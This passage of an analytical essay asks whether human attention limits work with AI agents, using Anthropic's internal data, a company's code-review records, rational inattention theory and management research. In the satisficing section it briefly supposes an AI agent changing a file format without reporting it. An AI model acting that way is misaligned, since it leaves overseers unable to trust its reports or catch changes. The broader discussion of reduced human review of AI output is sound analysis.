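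Suppose 20 requests are waiting, each takes three minutes to answer, and one is urgent. If the labels are reliable, the director answers the urgent request at once. If every request carries the same label and the director takes them in random order, the urgent one waits about 28 minutes on average. Answering all 20 takes an hour in both cases, but bad labels lead the director to attend to the wrong requests first. The director can avoid that only by giving the requests more attention, for instance by skimming all 20 for 15 seconds each, which adds five minutes.

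Hochstein traces the problem to agents lacking some model of what the people around them are trying to do and what state they are in. Without one, an agent can't judge when its question is worth an interruption. Gary Klein, David Woods and three co-authors described this gap more than twenty years ago in a paper on making automation a "team player". More human hours would relieve the engineer, but so would agents that ranked their own requests properly. The complaint is therefore partly about the quality of the agents.

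Anthropic's staff responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call meta-work: managing, monitoring and building tools for AI agents rather than doing the task itself. Its share of employees' interactive Claude sessions rose from about 10% in fall 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. People wrote specifications for jobs involving several agents, set one agent to review another's output, and built monitors to follow the work and, in one case, an agent to sort requests from other agents. Dominguez adds that staff had 8,500 written standing instructions for their agents, up from a few hundred a year earlier.

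The 22% is a share of sessions, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which summarizes a *Guardian* article, gives it as a share of employees' time. A session can last a minute or a day, so meta-work might take up much more or much less than 22% of an employee's week.

A rise in meta-work is what one would expect if attention had become scarce, since much of it is an attempt to save attention. It's harder to say whether the attempt succeeds. A monitor that takes two hours to build and saves ten minutes a day makes up for its building time in 12 working days, provided the agents it monitors don't change before then. Some of the increase may have little to do with scarcity. The infrastructure group had the highest share of meta-work, at 29%, and building tools for others is a large part of what such groups do anyway.

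The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, and technical staff who manage nobody spent 16% more. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes part of the increase to the company's growth. But if answering agents quickly were the best use of an engineer's time, one might expect engineers to spend less time in meetings. Perhaps they can't, or perhaps agreeing with colleagues on what to build is worth more than a prompt reply to an agent, in which case the company is right to let agents wait.

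### Why agents wait

The 80% figure depends partly on how fast the agents are, so it isn't direct evidence of a bottleneck. Suppose an agent works for 10 minutes and then waits 10 minutes for a reply, so it waits half the time. If a new model does the same work in two and a half minutes and the person still takes 10 to reply, the agent waits 80% of the time, even though each round now takes 12.5 minutes instead of 20.

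The figure does show that faster replies would now save more time within a session than faster agents. In the example, halving the reply time would cut each round to 7.5 minutes, while doubling the agent's speed again would cut it only to 11.25 minutes. To that extent, Wilmers and colleagues are right that people delay the agents.

But a reply can also be slow because the director is off work. If an agent works from five to six in the evening and its director answers at nine the next morning, the agent has waited for 15 of the 16 hours, and the director was asleep for much of that time. If the 80% includes many nights and weekends, it partly reflects office hours rather than a shortage of attention, and a night shift would reduce it even if nobody thought faster.

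People may also let agents wait on purpose. A doctor's waiting room is usually full partly because the doctor's time is scarce and partly because the practice would rather have patients wait than leave the doctor idle. Delays matter much less for agents than for patients. If the six agent hours per employee hour exclude waiting, there are 30 hours of open sessions for every hour an employee works. Nobody could answer that many agents promptly, but that may not matter, because the chips can serve other sessions while one waits. Hochstein points out that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

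Agents can wait a long time even when no person is involved. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed one night in which coding agents built 11 features for a phone app over 14.6 hours. An AI session acted as the manager, approving the plans and merging the results. The model was working only 26% of the time, and much of the rest went to ordinary programming delays, such as running tests and building the app. After a few changes to the setup, the next run produced twice as many features. This is one developer's project, and time spent on tests isn't the same as time spent waiting for a person. But it suggests that instant replies from people would speed agents up by less than the 80% figure implies, because other delays would take up some of the time agents now spend waiting for people.

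Output at Anthropic has also risen a lot, even though attention was supposedly the limit. Dominguez reports that engineers were making 5.1 times as many commits (saved sets of changes to code) as in December 2025, and legal staff were processing 3.1 times as many contracts. To separate the effect of agents from the company's growth, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who had not yet adopted them, and found that commits rose quickly after adoption. They also compared code that agents wrote with code that the same employee wrote by hand in the same month and directory, and found no significant difference in how much of it engineers removed or reverted within 90 days.

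Dominguez trusts the commit count less than any other number in the study, and a commit can be almost any size. Taken at face value, the count implies that each commit took about a fifth as much of an engineer's time as before, if hours stayed the same. The attention each piece of work needs is clearly not fixed, and at Anthropic it has been falling fast, though attention could still be what limits output.

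Anthropic is unlike most other companies. It tripled in size in a year, its staff have early access to its models, and one employee described an "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything. People who had to justify each agent's running costs would probably start fewer agents and have fewer requests to answer. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the findings, because it sells agents and might well prefer to find that the limit lies in the people who use them. Bot Mutiny reports that researchers who spoke to the *Guardian* questioned the study's motives and framing ahead of an expected stock market listing.

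### Anthropic's customers

Some of the same researchers also studied other companies. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), they conducted 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. According to the interviewees, layoffs were rare, but companies were hiring fewer people. They often got the most value from AI when they changed people's jobs and the organization of work to suit it.

Reorganizing can save attention if it frees people from routine work and gives them time to direct agents. Kapoor and colleagues would predict reorganization equally well, since they expect organizational change to determine the pace of AI adoption. Morale may also matter. *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks* (Cawley, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that leaders who push AI can make workers feel watched, and people who feel watched may hold back for reasons unrelated to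 how busy they are.

Interviews are useful for learning about such things but poor for measuring them, so they can't establish whether agents at these companies also wait 80% of the time. The study also leaves out any companies that tried AI and gave it up, because all its participants were Claude customers.

### A company that asked for twice the output

The clearest evidence of people running short of attention comes from a medium-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told developers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before it merges into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to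 April 2026.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use it with the change over the same months among developers whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start. Two methods that compared them only with developers who hadn't yet started gave average increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically firm.

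He and his colleagues also checked whether developers had split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

Meanwhile, the company's total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and its number of reviewers by only 1.5, so the load on each reviewer doubled. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and wrote comments on 21%, down from about 39%. AI reviewers covered 84%, up from about 19%.

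Percentages of a growing total can mislead, so it helps to convert them into counts. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026:

| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests, but the number of reviewers also grew by half, so the number per reviewer hardly changed. A study by He and colleagues found the same pattern for the median reviewer, who commented on about three a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Nearly all of the extra load went into these silent approvals. If reviewers had had attention to spare, at least some of that load would probably have gone into careful reviews.

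Another possible explanation is that the AI reviewers had already caught the problems, leaving people with less to say. But among pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size, those the company labeled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than the others and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. This is evidence against the explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because the pull requests labeled as AI-written may have been more complicated in ways that size doesn't capture.

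Attention limited how much code people reviewed carefully, but not how much the company merged. If managers had insisted that people comment on 39% of pull requests, as before, the 65 commented reviews in the table would have been enough for only about 167 pull requests instead of 310. The company let automated review and automatic approval handle the rest, which in effect lowered the amount of human attention a finished task required.

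It isn't clear what the company lost by this. The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps many of the earlier reviews had been unnecessary. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss defects, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain, and some of those problems take longer to appear than the study lasted. Their result rules out a sudden collapse in quality, but not a gradual decline.

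Other results from the same company are consistent with different bottlenecks. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and doubled after about nine months of use, which looks more like learning a skill than running out of time. Adoption raised output by 44% in codebases started since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. A general shortage of attention wouldn't explain that difference. Old code may be harder for agents to work on, or each change may take more human attention, but the figures don't show which.

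At one company, monthly spending on Claude Code per developer rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. Something other than compute was evidently holding output back, perhaps attention, skill or the state of the code. The company set no limits on spending and had many new projects, so He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

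A wider sample gives some support to their findings on review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. For contributors whom the paper calls "fleet operators", it fell below 30%. However, their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before people used coding agents, so agents can't account for the whole gap. The 8-point difference also disappears when the paper weights the results by contributor. Comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of pull request, including those without AI, which is consistent with reviewers spreading the same effort over more code.

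### Code, releases and downloads

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the effects of AI coding tools past merged code to the software that developers release and people download. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by 30%, according to MIT Sloan's September 2026 article "AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?". Downloads did not rise by a similar amount.

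If the two figures describe the same projects, each release now involves about twice as much coding activity as before. Scarce attention could explain this, since people have to decide what belongs in a release and whether it is ready. But so could fixed release schedules, slow testing, larger releases or extra code that nobody needed. To show that attention was responsible, researchers would have to find finished work waiting for someone's decision, as He and colleagues could with pull requests.

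The downloads depend even less on the developers' own attention. A developer with unlimited time to direct agents could release many more programs, but people might not want them. Even if they did, they would need time to find each program and learn to use it. This limit is closer to Simon's original argument than any limit inside the software companies, because the scarce attention would be that of the people who receive the product.

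## How a person with limited attention should divide it

A reviewer who approves an AI-written change without reading it may be careless, or may be saving time for something that matters more. To tell which, we need to know how an ideal director would divide limited attention. The economic theory of rational inattention offers an answer. It assumes that people choose what to notice because taking in information takes effort, and that they divide their limited attention as well as possible.

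### Putting a price on information

The economist Christopher Sims developed the theory to explain why prices and spending respond slowly to news that is freely available. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, assumed that people take in information through a channel of finite capacity, which limits how closely their actions can follow what they observe. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2023), in *Rational Inattention*, review how economists have since applied the idea, in fields from monetary policy to hiring. They open with Simon's passage on the poverty of attention and present the theory as a way to formalize it.

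That requires a measure of information. The usual one is a reduction in uncertainty, and the usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 to study communication. If the possible states of the world have probabilities P1, P2 and so on, then:

entropy = −(P1·log P1 + P2·log P2 + …)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. An AI output with a 5% chance of being faulty has 0.29 bits, and one with a 1% chance has 0.08, because the director is already fairly sure of the answer. The information a person takes in by looking is the average fall in entropy, and each bit counts as a loss of λ (the Greek letter lambda).

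As Matějka and McKay explain in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), this cost is proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions a person would expect to ask if they always asked the best ones. The number for a single output can be a fraction, such as 0.08, because one question can cover many outputs. If one output in a hundred is faulty, asking whether a batch of 50 contains any fault will clear it more often than not. With the best sequence of questions, a person needs eight or nine on average to find the faulty outputs among 100.

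Sims gave people a fixed amount of attention instead of a price for it, so λ in his version is the shadow cost of using that attention. *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) likewise treats λ as the value of using a manager's attention on other tasks. λ can therefore rise when a director takes on more agents, even if each agent's work stays the same.

### The choice formula

Matějka and McKay worked out how a person who uses attention optimally would choose among a list of actions. The chance of choosing action *i* is:

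P(i | v) = P0(i)·exp(v(i)/λ) ÷ [sum over all actions j of P0(j)·exp(v(j)/λ)]

Here *v* is the true state of the world, meaning the payoff of every action, which the person doesn't know in advance. The payoff of action *i* in that state is v(i), and P(i | v) is the chance that the person picks *i* when the state is *v*. P0(i) is the chance of picking *i* averaged over all the states the person thinks possible, so it measures how appealing the action is before the person gathers any information. Because exp is the natural exponential, λ is now the cost per natural unit of information, which is about 1.44 bits. Dividing by the sum makes the chances add up to 1.

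When λ is close to zero, the person nearly always picks the best action. When λ is very large, the payoffs hardly matter and the person goes by how appealing each action seemed beforehand. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as halving λ, so people should look more carefully when the stakes are higher, just as they would if looking took less effort.

The person chooses each action's prior appeal to maximize expected payoff minus the value of the attention used to get information. The best prior appeal for some actions may be zero. The person then never takes those actions, even in states where they would be best, because learning when to take them would use more attention than it is worth.

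Matějka and McKay also proved that an optimal inspector never obtains two different findings that lead to the same action. A director who will either accept a report or send it back needs to know only whether it is acceptable. Working out whether an acceptable report is good or excellent would waste attention, unless the director also had to decide whether to give the same agent harder work and the answer could affect that decision.

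### An inspection example

Suppose a director can either accept or rework each output of an AI system, and a fraction *p* of outputs are faulty. Reworking an output carries a loss of 1, whether or not it is faulty. Accepting a faulty output carries a loss of 10, and accepting a good one carries none. If the director can't inspect the outputs, accepting all of them is best as long as *p* is below 10%.

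When the director can look, accepting everything without looking is still optimal if:

(1 − p)·exp(−1/λ) + p·exp(9/λ) ≤ 1

The −1 is there because reworking a good output is 1 worse than accepting it, and the 9 because reworking a faulty one is 9 better. While the weighted average stays at or below 1, the gain from reworking some outputs doesn't cover the cost of finding out which ones. Solving for *p* gives the highest fault rate at which the director should never look:

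p = (1 − exp(−1/λ)) ÷ (exp(9/λ) − exp(−1/λ))

The threshold is about 0.44% at λ = 2 and 2.5% at λ = 4. As λ grows, it approaches 10%, the threshold for a director who can't look at all. A sufficiently bad system isn't worth inspecting either. At λ = 2, the director should rework everything without looking once about 40% of outputs are faulty, and at λ = 4 once about 24% are.

When a person's attention has more valuable uses elsewhere, it is rational to check AI output less, because finding a problem takes more valuable attention but prevents the same loss. It is also rational to check less when the AI is more reliable, because checking is worthwhile only if it might change the decision, and it almost never does when nearly every output is good.

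At a fault rate of 1% and λ = 2, the director checks carefully enough to catch 57% of faulty outputs. If the director then takes on so many other agents that λ doubles to 4, the fault rate below which checking is not worthwhile rises to 2.5%, and the optimal choice is to stop checking. Both amounts of checking were optimal when the director chose them, though the director would seem to a colleague to have become careless.

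In the next table, λ stays at 2 while the AI becomes more reliable. The figures are averages per 1,000 outputs, and the last column is in the same units as the cost of reworking.

| Fault rate | Faulty outputs | Faults caught | Faults accepted | Cost of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 96.7 | 3.3 | 280 |
| 5% | 50 | 46.1 | 3.9 | 191 |
| 1% | 10 | 5.7 | 4.3 | 37 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 0.6 | 4.4 | 4 |
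| 0.4% | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

As the fault rate falls from 10% to 0.5%, the number of faults that get through rises slightly. The director gets the whole benefit of better AI, in the form of less inspection and rework. The share of accepted outputs with faults stays at the 0.44% threshold until the AI's own fault rate falls below it. Until then, people who receive the accepted work would see no improvement, even though the AI had made twenty times fewer mistakes. This is an example of what Maćkowiak and colleagues call posterior invariance, meaning that small changes in what people believe beforehand often don't change the set of beliefs they hold after looking.

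### Rare and severe faults

How rare a fault must be before an ideal director ignores it depends heavily on its severity. If accepting a faulty output causes a loss of 20 instead of 10, the threshold at λ = 2 falls from 0.44% to about 0.003%, or one output in 34,000. An ideal director would therefore keep checking for disasters at rates far too low to justify checking for ordinary mistakes.

This result depends heavily on using entropy to measure how much attention a task takes. By that measure, looking for a rare fault takes little attention because a few well-chosen questions can clear a large batch. But someone checking code for a security hole usually has no such questions to ask and must read each change in full, however unlikely a hole is.

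Suppose instead that each check takes a fixed effort of 0.04, in the same units as the loss, and always finds the fault. Checking is then worthwhile when *p* times (the loss minus 1) is more than 0.04. The threshold is again 0.44% for a loss of 10, but it is 0.21% for a loss of 20. Doubling the loss roughly halves the threshold here, whereas under the entropy measure it divides the threshold by about 150. When every check takes the same effort, a fault that is a hundred times rarer has to do about a hundred times as much harm to justify checking.

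Laboratory evidence gives some reason to prefer a cost other than entropy for work like this. Dean and Neligh (2017), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, found that people adjusted their attention to incentives broadly as the theory implies, but not in the way entropy costs imply. In experiments of this kind, subjects see a hundred red and blue balls on a screen and judge how many are red. Telling 49 red balls from 51 is much harder than telling 10 from 90, but entropy assigns both tasks the same cost if the two possibilities are equally likely. Maćkowiak and colleagues also discuss an earlier experiment in which people made more errors when a signal appeared in an unusual place, although under entropy costs the likelihood of the place shouldn't have mattered. A severe fault in AI work is quite likely to be in an unusual place, so a human reviewer would probably catch far less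 than the 0.003% threshold implies.

Even a perfectly rational director may look too little when someone else bears the loss. Maćkowiak and colleagues report that people prepare less for rare events than is efficient when limited liability caps their losses. Suppose a faulty output does 1,000 units of harm but the director's firm pays only 10 of them. With a fault rate of 0.4% and λ = 2, the firm's best policy is never to look. The expected harm is then 4 units per output, although reworking every output would have cost only 1 unit each. The firm has enough attention to check, but finding these faults is worth much less to it than to the people they harm.

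The director may also be wrong about the fault rate. The theory doesn't require correct beliefs, but Maćkowiak and colleagues warn that wrong ones can do extra damage because they also misdirect attention. If a director at λ = 2 believes that 1% of outputs are faulty when 5% are, about 22 faulty outputs per 1,000 get through instead of 4. A director who believes the rate is 0.4% never checks, so all 50 get through. Without inspections, this director can learn of the error only from whatever goes wrong later. It can therefore be sensible to check a few outputs at random even where the optimal number under the formula is zero, because those checks also measure the fault rate *p*, which the formula takes as given.

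### Several matters at once

Directors also have to divide attention among different matters. Maćkowiak and colleagues give a rule for a manager who sets a price in response to a changing market condition. When losses grow with the square of the error and the condition follows a normal distribution, the best level of attention is:

attention = max(0, 1 − λ ÷ (2·s·a²·σ²))

Attention runs from 0 (ignoring the condition) to 1 (knowing it exactly). Here *s* is the stakes, *a* is how far the best price moves when the condition changes by one unit, and σ² is the condition's variance. If λ is 2 and both *s* and *a* are 1, a condition with a variance of 4 should get attention of 0.75, one with a variance of 2 should get 0.5, and one with a variance of 1 or less should get none. If the manager must follow several conditions separately, the rule applies to each.

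By the same reasoning, a director should watch the projects whose results are hard to predict and would greatly change the director's plans. A predictable project may deserve no attention, even if it is important.

Under this rule, two matters that are equally important and equally uncertain get equal attention. Dessein, Galeotti and Santos (2016) showed in *Rational Inattention and Organizational Focus* that this can be a mistake when tasks have to fit together. They started from March and Simon's 1958 distinction between coordinating by plan, where everyone does what they agreed in advance, and coordinating by feedback, where people tell one another about changes as they happen. Plans save attention but prevent anyone from responding to news.

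In their model, a firm has *n* tasks with one person in charge of each. Each person learns something about their own task that the others don't know. An engineer might discover, for example, that a part should be heavier. The engineer can change the part or leave it as planned. A change improves the part, but it causes trouble unless purchasing, manufacturing and sales find out and adjust. They find out in meetings, and the firm has only so much time for meetings. The best degree of response is:

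adaptiveness = φ ÷ (φ + β·(n − 1)·(1 − r))

φ is the importance of responding to news, β is the harm from a mismatch between tasks, and *r* is the chance that the others learn of the change. If they are certain to learn of it, adaptiveness is 1 and the engineer responds fully. If they probably won't, the engineer does better to stay close to the plan.

The more attention the others give the engineer, the more the engineer can safely change. The others then need to know more about those changes, so attention to the engineer becomes more valuable. Someone whom the others ignore has to stick to the plan and is therefore predictable, so listening to them really would be a waste of time. The first hours of attention to a task therefore bring increasing returns, but returns diminish once the others know nearly everything they need.

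An example with four identical tasks shows the effect. Let φ be 1 and β be 3, and suppose that *t* hours of meetings about a task give the others a chance of 1 − exp(−*t*) of learning what has changed. A task that gets no attention then has an adaptiveness of 0.1. The firm's gain is proportional to the total adaptiveness of the four tasks, which depends on how many of them share the meeting time:

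| Hours of meetings | One task | Two tasks | Three tasks | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 1.28 | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.33 |
| 12 | 1.30 | 2.16 | 2.68 | 2.76 |

With two hours, the firm should spend them all on one task, even though that task is no different from the others. With six hours it should discuss two tasks, and with twelve, all of them. Dessein and colleagues proved that a firm should focus on more tasks when it has more attention available, and on fewer when tasks are more numerous or more interdependent. When tasks differ in importance, the most important ones get the attention, and a task that becomes slightly less important can lose all the attention it had.

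Expertise can have a similar effect. In a related model, Dessein and Santos (2021), in *Managerial Style and Attention*, found that managers in complex environments allocate attention in ways that amplify small differences in what they are good at, while in simpler environments their allocation reduces those differences.

Suppose a director has four AI agents building parts of the same program. Under the focus argument, the director would let one or two of them depart from the original design, discuss those changes thoroughly, and hold the others to fixed specifications. The argument doesn't apply if the agents work on unrelated projects, because a change in one project can't cause trouble in another. It is also weaker if the agents can reliably read one another's changes without the director's help, since attention to changes is then less scarce.

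The argument depends on the ignored agents following the plan. In the model they do, because departing from it would hurt the firm, whose interests everyone shares. An AI agent that changes a file format without reporting it breaks that condition. Ignoring the agent is safe only if something else, such as an automatic test, would expose the change.

### Satisficing

Simon doubted that people optimize at all. He thought they "satisfice", meaning they stop at an option that is good enough. *Rationality as Process and as Product of Thought* (Simon, 1978) compares the two approaches to search. An optimizer stops searching when the effort of looking at one more option equals the expected improvement. A satisficer stops when an option exceeds an aspiration level, which gradually adjusts to the options seen so far. Simon said he chose his own profession this way, taking the first one that sounded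 fascinating, before he had heard of molecular biology.

Suppose an agent can produce any number of designs, with quality spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each design the director examines subtracts 2 points from the final result. An optimizer accepts the first design above 80. On average this takes five looks and yields a design rated 90, or 80 after subtracting 10 points for the looks. A satisficer who accepts anything above 70 needs about 3.3 looks and ends up with 78.3. The satisficer does only 1.7 points worse and doesn't need to know how quality is distributed. If the agent could never produce anything better than 60, an optimizer who kept the threshold of 80 would search forever, while a satisficer would gradually lower the aspiration level and stop.

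Simon's deeper objection was to treating human limits as just another cost. Economists' theories of search and of teams turned limits on what people can know into costs of searching or communicating. Simon described the limits as "externalized" in such theories, because the people in the models could still optimize perfectly once the costs were included. He was writing 25 years before Sims's article, but his objection applies to rational inattention too. The inspection example assumes that the director has trouble taking in information but can easily solve an equation with exponentials in it. Dividing attention optimally among a dozen agents would be harder than many of the decisions that need the attention. Simon pointed out that real problems are generally enormous compared with those that even the largest computers can solve. Computers have improved vastly since 1978 and could easily solve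 the director's equation, but someone would still have to supply the fault rate, the losses and the value of the director's time.

Maćkowiak and colleagues accept that real people don't solve such problems. They defend the theory as a benchmark, or an "as-if" model, that works best for decisions people make repeatedly. A personnel manager who reads hundreds of CVs a day can work out once which lines matter and reuse the answer, or can learn it from experience. Drivers know where to look for traffic signs, but if the car in front bursts a tire and spins, they are unlikely to pick out the most useful information in time.

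By that standard, the theory should suit a director who approves similar changes every day better than one who has just started using a new kind of agent. Even the experienced director may direct attention badly if the developer replaces the model every few months, because habits that suited the old model's mistakes may not suit the new one's. People also direct their attention for reasons that have little to do with its value. Maćkowiak and colleagues cite a study that found investors logged into their accounts less often after the market fell. If directors similarly avoid looking at work they fear is bad, the benchmark won't predict what they do, though it can still show how much they lose by avoiding it.

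In the inspection example, satisficing and optimizing often lead to nearly the same result. At λ = 2 and a fault rate of 0.5%, just above the threshold, the expected loss per output is 0.0499 under the optimal policy and 0.05 if the director never looks, so getting the threshold slightly wrong makes almost no difference. At a fault rate of 5% the gap is larger, 0.35 against 0.5, but a director wouldn't need the formula to see that one faulty output in twenty is too many to ignore. Simon made a similar point about economics in general, that showing one option is better than another takes much simpler reasoning than finding the exact point where they are equal. A rough rule for when to look is good enough if the director knows roughly how often the AI fails and how much harm a failure does.

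## Where managers' attention goes

A rule for dividing attention helps only if people follow it. Few people have directed AI agents for long, but managers have a similar job. They set goals, answer questions and judge other people's work, and researchers have studied since the 1950s how managers divide their attention.

### One goal at a time

Much of this research starts from *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*, a 1963 book by Richard Cyert and James March, Simon's colleagues at the Carnegie Institute of Technology. They treated a firm as a coalition whose members want different things, whereas economists usually treated it as one person maximizing profit. Some of the members' goals have no common scale, as Augier (2009) notes in *Cyert, March, and the Carnegie School*, so a manager can't add them up and pick the option with the highest total.

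Cyert and March thought that firms get around this by attending to goals one at a time. Suppose a firm's factory managers want to produce the same amount every week, while its customers want rush orders. The firm keeps production steady until customers complain, and then fills rush orders until the factory's costs rise too far. Managers never consider the two goals together, so they don't have to work out the best compromise. This can go on for years if the firm has enough spare stock, staff or money to survive neglecting each goal in turn.

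According to Cyert and March, managers search for solutions mostly when a result falls short of a target, and they stop once it is back on target. They also look near the symptom first. If sales drop in one region, they examine the sales team there before asking whether the product is out of date.

The targets move too. Cyert and March made each new target a weighted average:

next target = a × last target + b × last result + c × similar firms' last result

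The weights *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1. A firm like this can miss a slow decline. Suppose it ignores other firms and gives equal weight to its last target and its last result. If its rate of on-time deliveries falls by one percentage point every quarter, the target falls too, and the shortfall never exceeds two points. A manager who investigates only shortfalls of five points or more would not act as the rate fell from 90% to 80%, but would investigate a sudden drop of six points at once. Giving some weight to similar firms helps, unless they are declining as well.

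The book influenced management research much more than it influenced economics. Greve (2003), for example, returned to it to explain how firms set goals and change in response to feedback about their performance.

### Putting out fires

If managers move from one problem to the next, their attention will tend to go to whatever is doing worst. That sounds like bad management, but there is a mathematical case for it. Radner and Rothschild (1975), in *On the allocation of effort*, studied a manager whose projects tend to improve with attention and decline without it. If a project gets a share *a* of the manager's effort, then:

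expected change = a·G − (1 − a)·D

*G* is how much the project gains in a period of full attention, and *D* is how much it loses in a period without any. Luck also moves each project up or down.

Suppose a manager has four identical projects. Each gains 5 points in a week of full attention and loses 1 in a week of neglect, and luck adds or subtracts about 3 points in a typical week (a standard deviation of 3). Each starts at 20 points and fails if it reaches zero. The table compares three rules:

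| Rule | Average weekly change | Total | Chance that a project eventually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give every project an equal share | +0.5 each | +2 | About 1 in 3 |
| Always help the worst-off ("putting out fires") | +0.5 each | +2 | Well under 1 in 100 |
| Always back the leader | +5 for one, −1 for the others | +2 | Certain |

The total is the same each time because the manager has the same effort to give and every project responds to it equally. But when the manager divides effort equally, an unlucky project gets no extra help. Putting out fires keeps the four projects close together, so one project's good luck frees effort for an unlucky one.

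The best rule depends on what the projects are for. If they are four parts of one product, the firm needs all of them, and the manager should attend to whichever is in the most trouble. If they are four rival designs and the firm will use only the best, it makes more sense to concentrate on the one that is ahead. Schwarz and Severinov (2009), in *Investment Tournaments*, studied problems of the second kind, such as choosing a career after sampling several professions. They found that in a broad range of cases a person should, in each period, put everything into the option that looks most promising at the time.

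Always working on the project in the worst shape can also reduce total progress when projects respond differently to attention. Suppose a manager has two projects. Both lose 1 point in a week of neglect, but in a week of full attention one gains 5 points and the other gains 1. To keep them level, the manager gives three-quarters of the effort to the project that benefits less. Both then improve by half a point a week, for a total of 1. An equal split would give a total of 2, and giving everything to the responsive project would give 4, but the other project would fail.

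A manager can have too many projects for any rule to work. With *n* identical projects, the best average rate at which all of them can improve together is (G + D)/n − D. In the first example that is 0.2 points a week for five projects and zero for six. Radner and Rothschild showed that once this rate is zero or below, at least one project is certain to fail eventually, however the manager divides the effort. A manager who is always behind may therefore need fewer projects, because better priorities would only delay the failure.

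In the model, the manager knows how every project is doing and can switch between them freely. Seshadri and Shapira's *Managerial Allocation of Time and Effort* brought the theory closer to office life by adding interruptions and tasks of differing complexity. Knowing which project is worst off may be harder than switching freely, because someone has to report the trouble and the manager has to notice the report.

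### How issues reach a manager

In *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (Ocasio, 1997), the American management scholar William Ocasio argued that what decision-makers do depends on which issues and answers they focus on, and that their focus depends on the situation they are in. The firm shapes that situation through its rules, resources and relationships. These determine which issues come up in which meetings and procedures, and who is present.

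Suppose two chemical companies each have a slow leak at one plant. At the first, the plant manager reports on safety at a monthly meeting that the chief executive attends. At the second, the same report goes into a database that head office consults after accidents. Both chief executives may care equally about safety, but the first company is much more likely to act. On Ocasio's view, the second company should put the report on the agenda of a meeting its chief executive attends, because telling the chief executive to care more would achieve little.

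Ocasio later revised the theory because researchers were using the word "attention" for several different things. *Attention to Attention* (Ocasio, 2011) borrows a distinction from neuroscience between three kinds of attention. Roughly, selective attention is picking one thing out from others, executive attention is deliberately managing competing demands, and vigilance is staying alert over time. Ocasio also separated attention that follows a person's expectations from attention that a stimulus captures. A manager may discover a late delivery by checking for one or because an angry customer telephones, but a manager who relies on calls will hear only about the deliveries that make somebody angry enough to call.

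More recently, Joseph and colleagues (2024), in *Research frontiers on the attention-based view of the firm*, described strategy itself as a pattern of organizational attention. They also discussed emotions and how attention changes over time. Brielmaier and Friesl (2022), in *The attention-based view*, reviewed 173 articles on the theory and found the research complex and incoherent. Other critics object that the theory treats communication mainly as information passing through channels and neglects what people do in everyday conversation and physical work.

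A more basic difficulty is that researchers rarely observe managers' attention directly, and often count words in companies' letters to shareholders instead. A letter that mentions safety ten times may reflect what the chief executive thinks about, or what the lawyers wanted in it. Inferring attention from a firm's actions would be worse, because no evidence could then contradict the claim that firms act on what their managers notice.

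### What chief executives do all week

Diaries measure attention more directly. In a well-known 1973 study, Henry Mintzberg closely followed five chief executives for a week each. Bandiera, Prat and colleagues (2020), in *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance*, did something similar with 1,114 chief executives of manufacturing firms in Brazil, France, Germany, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. For one week, interviewers telephoned each executive or their assistant every morning to ask what was planned and every evening to ask what had happened. The diaries cover 42,233 activities and about 50 working hours per executive.

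The executives spent 70% of their time with other people, in person or remotely. Only 4% of their time went to activities that they or their assistants described as responses to an emergency, and they canceled just under 10% of what they had planned.

However, the diaries left out anything that lasted less than 15 minutes. An executive could have spent an hour a day, about a tenth of the working day, on 12 five-minute interruptions, and none would have been recorded. A planned meeting can also be about a problem that somebody else put on the agenda. Only 17% of the executives approached took part, and those with the most chaotic weeks may well have refused.

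Bandiera and colleagues then looked for activities that tended to occur in the same diaries, using a kind of algorithm more often applied to text, and found two patterns. "Managers" visited plants and met production staff or suppliers one at a time. "Leaders" spent more time with other top executives and in meetings that brought several departments together. Most executives mixed the two, and an index from 0 to 1 measured how close each came to the pure leader pattern.

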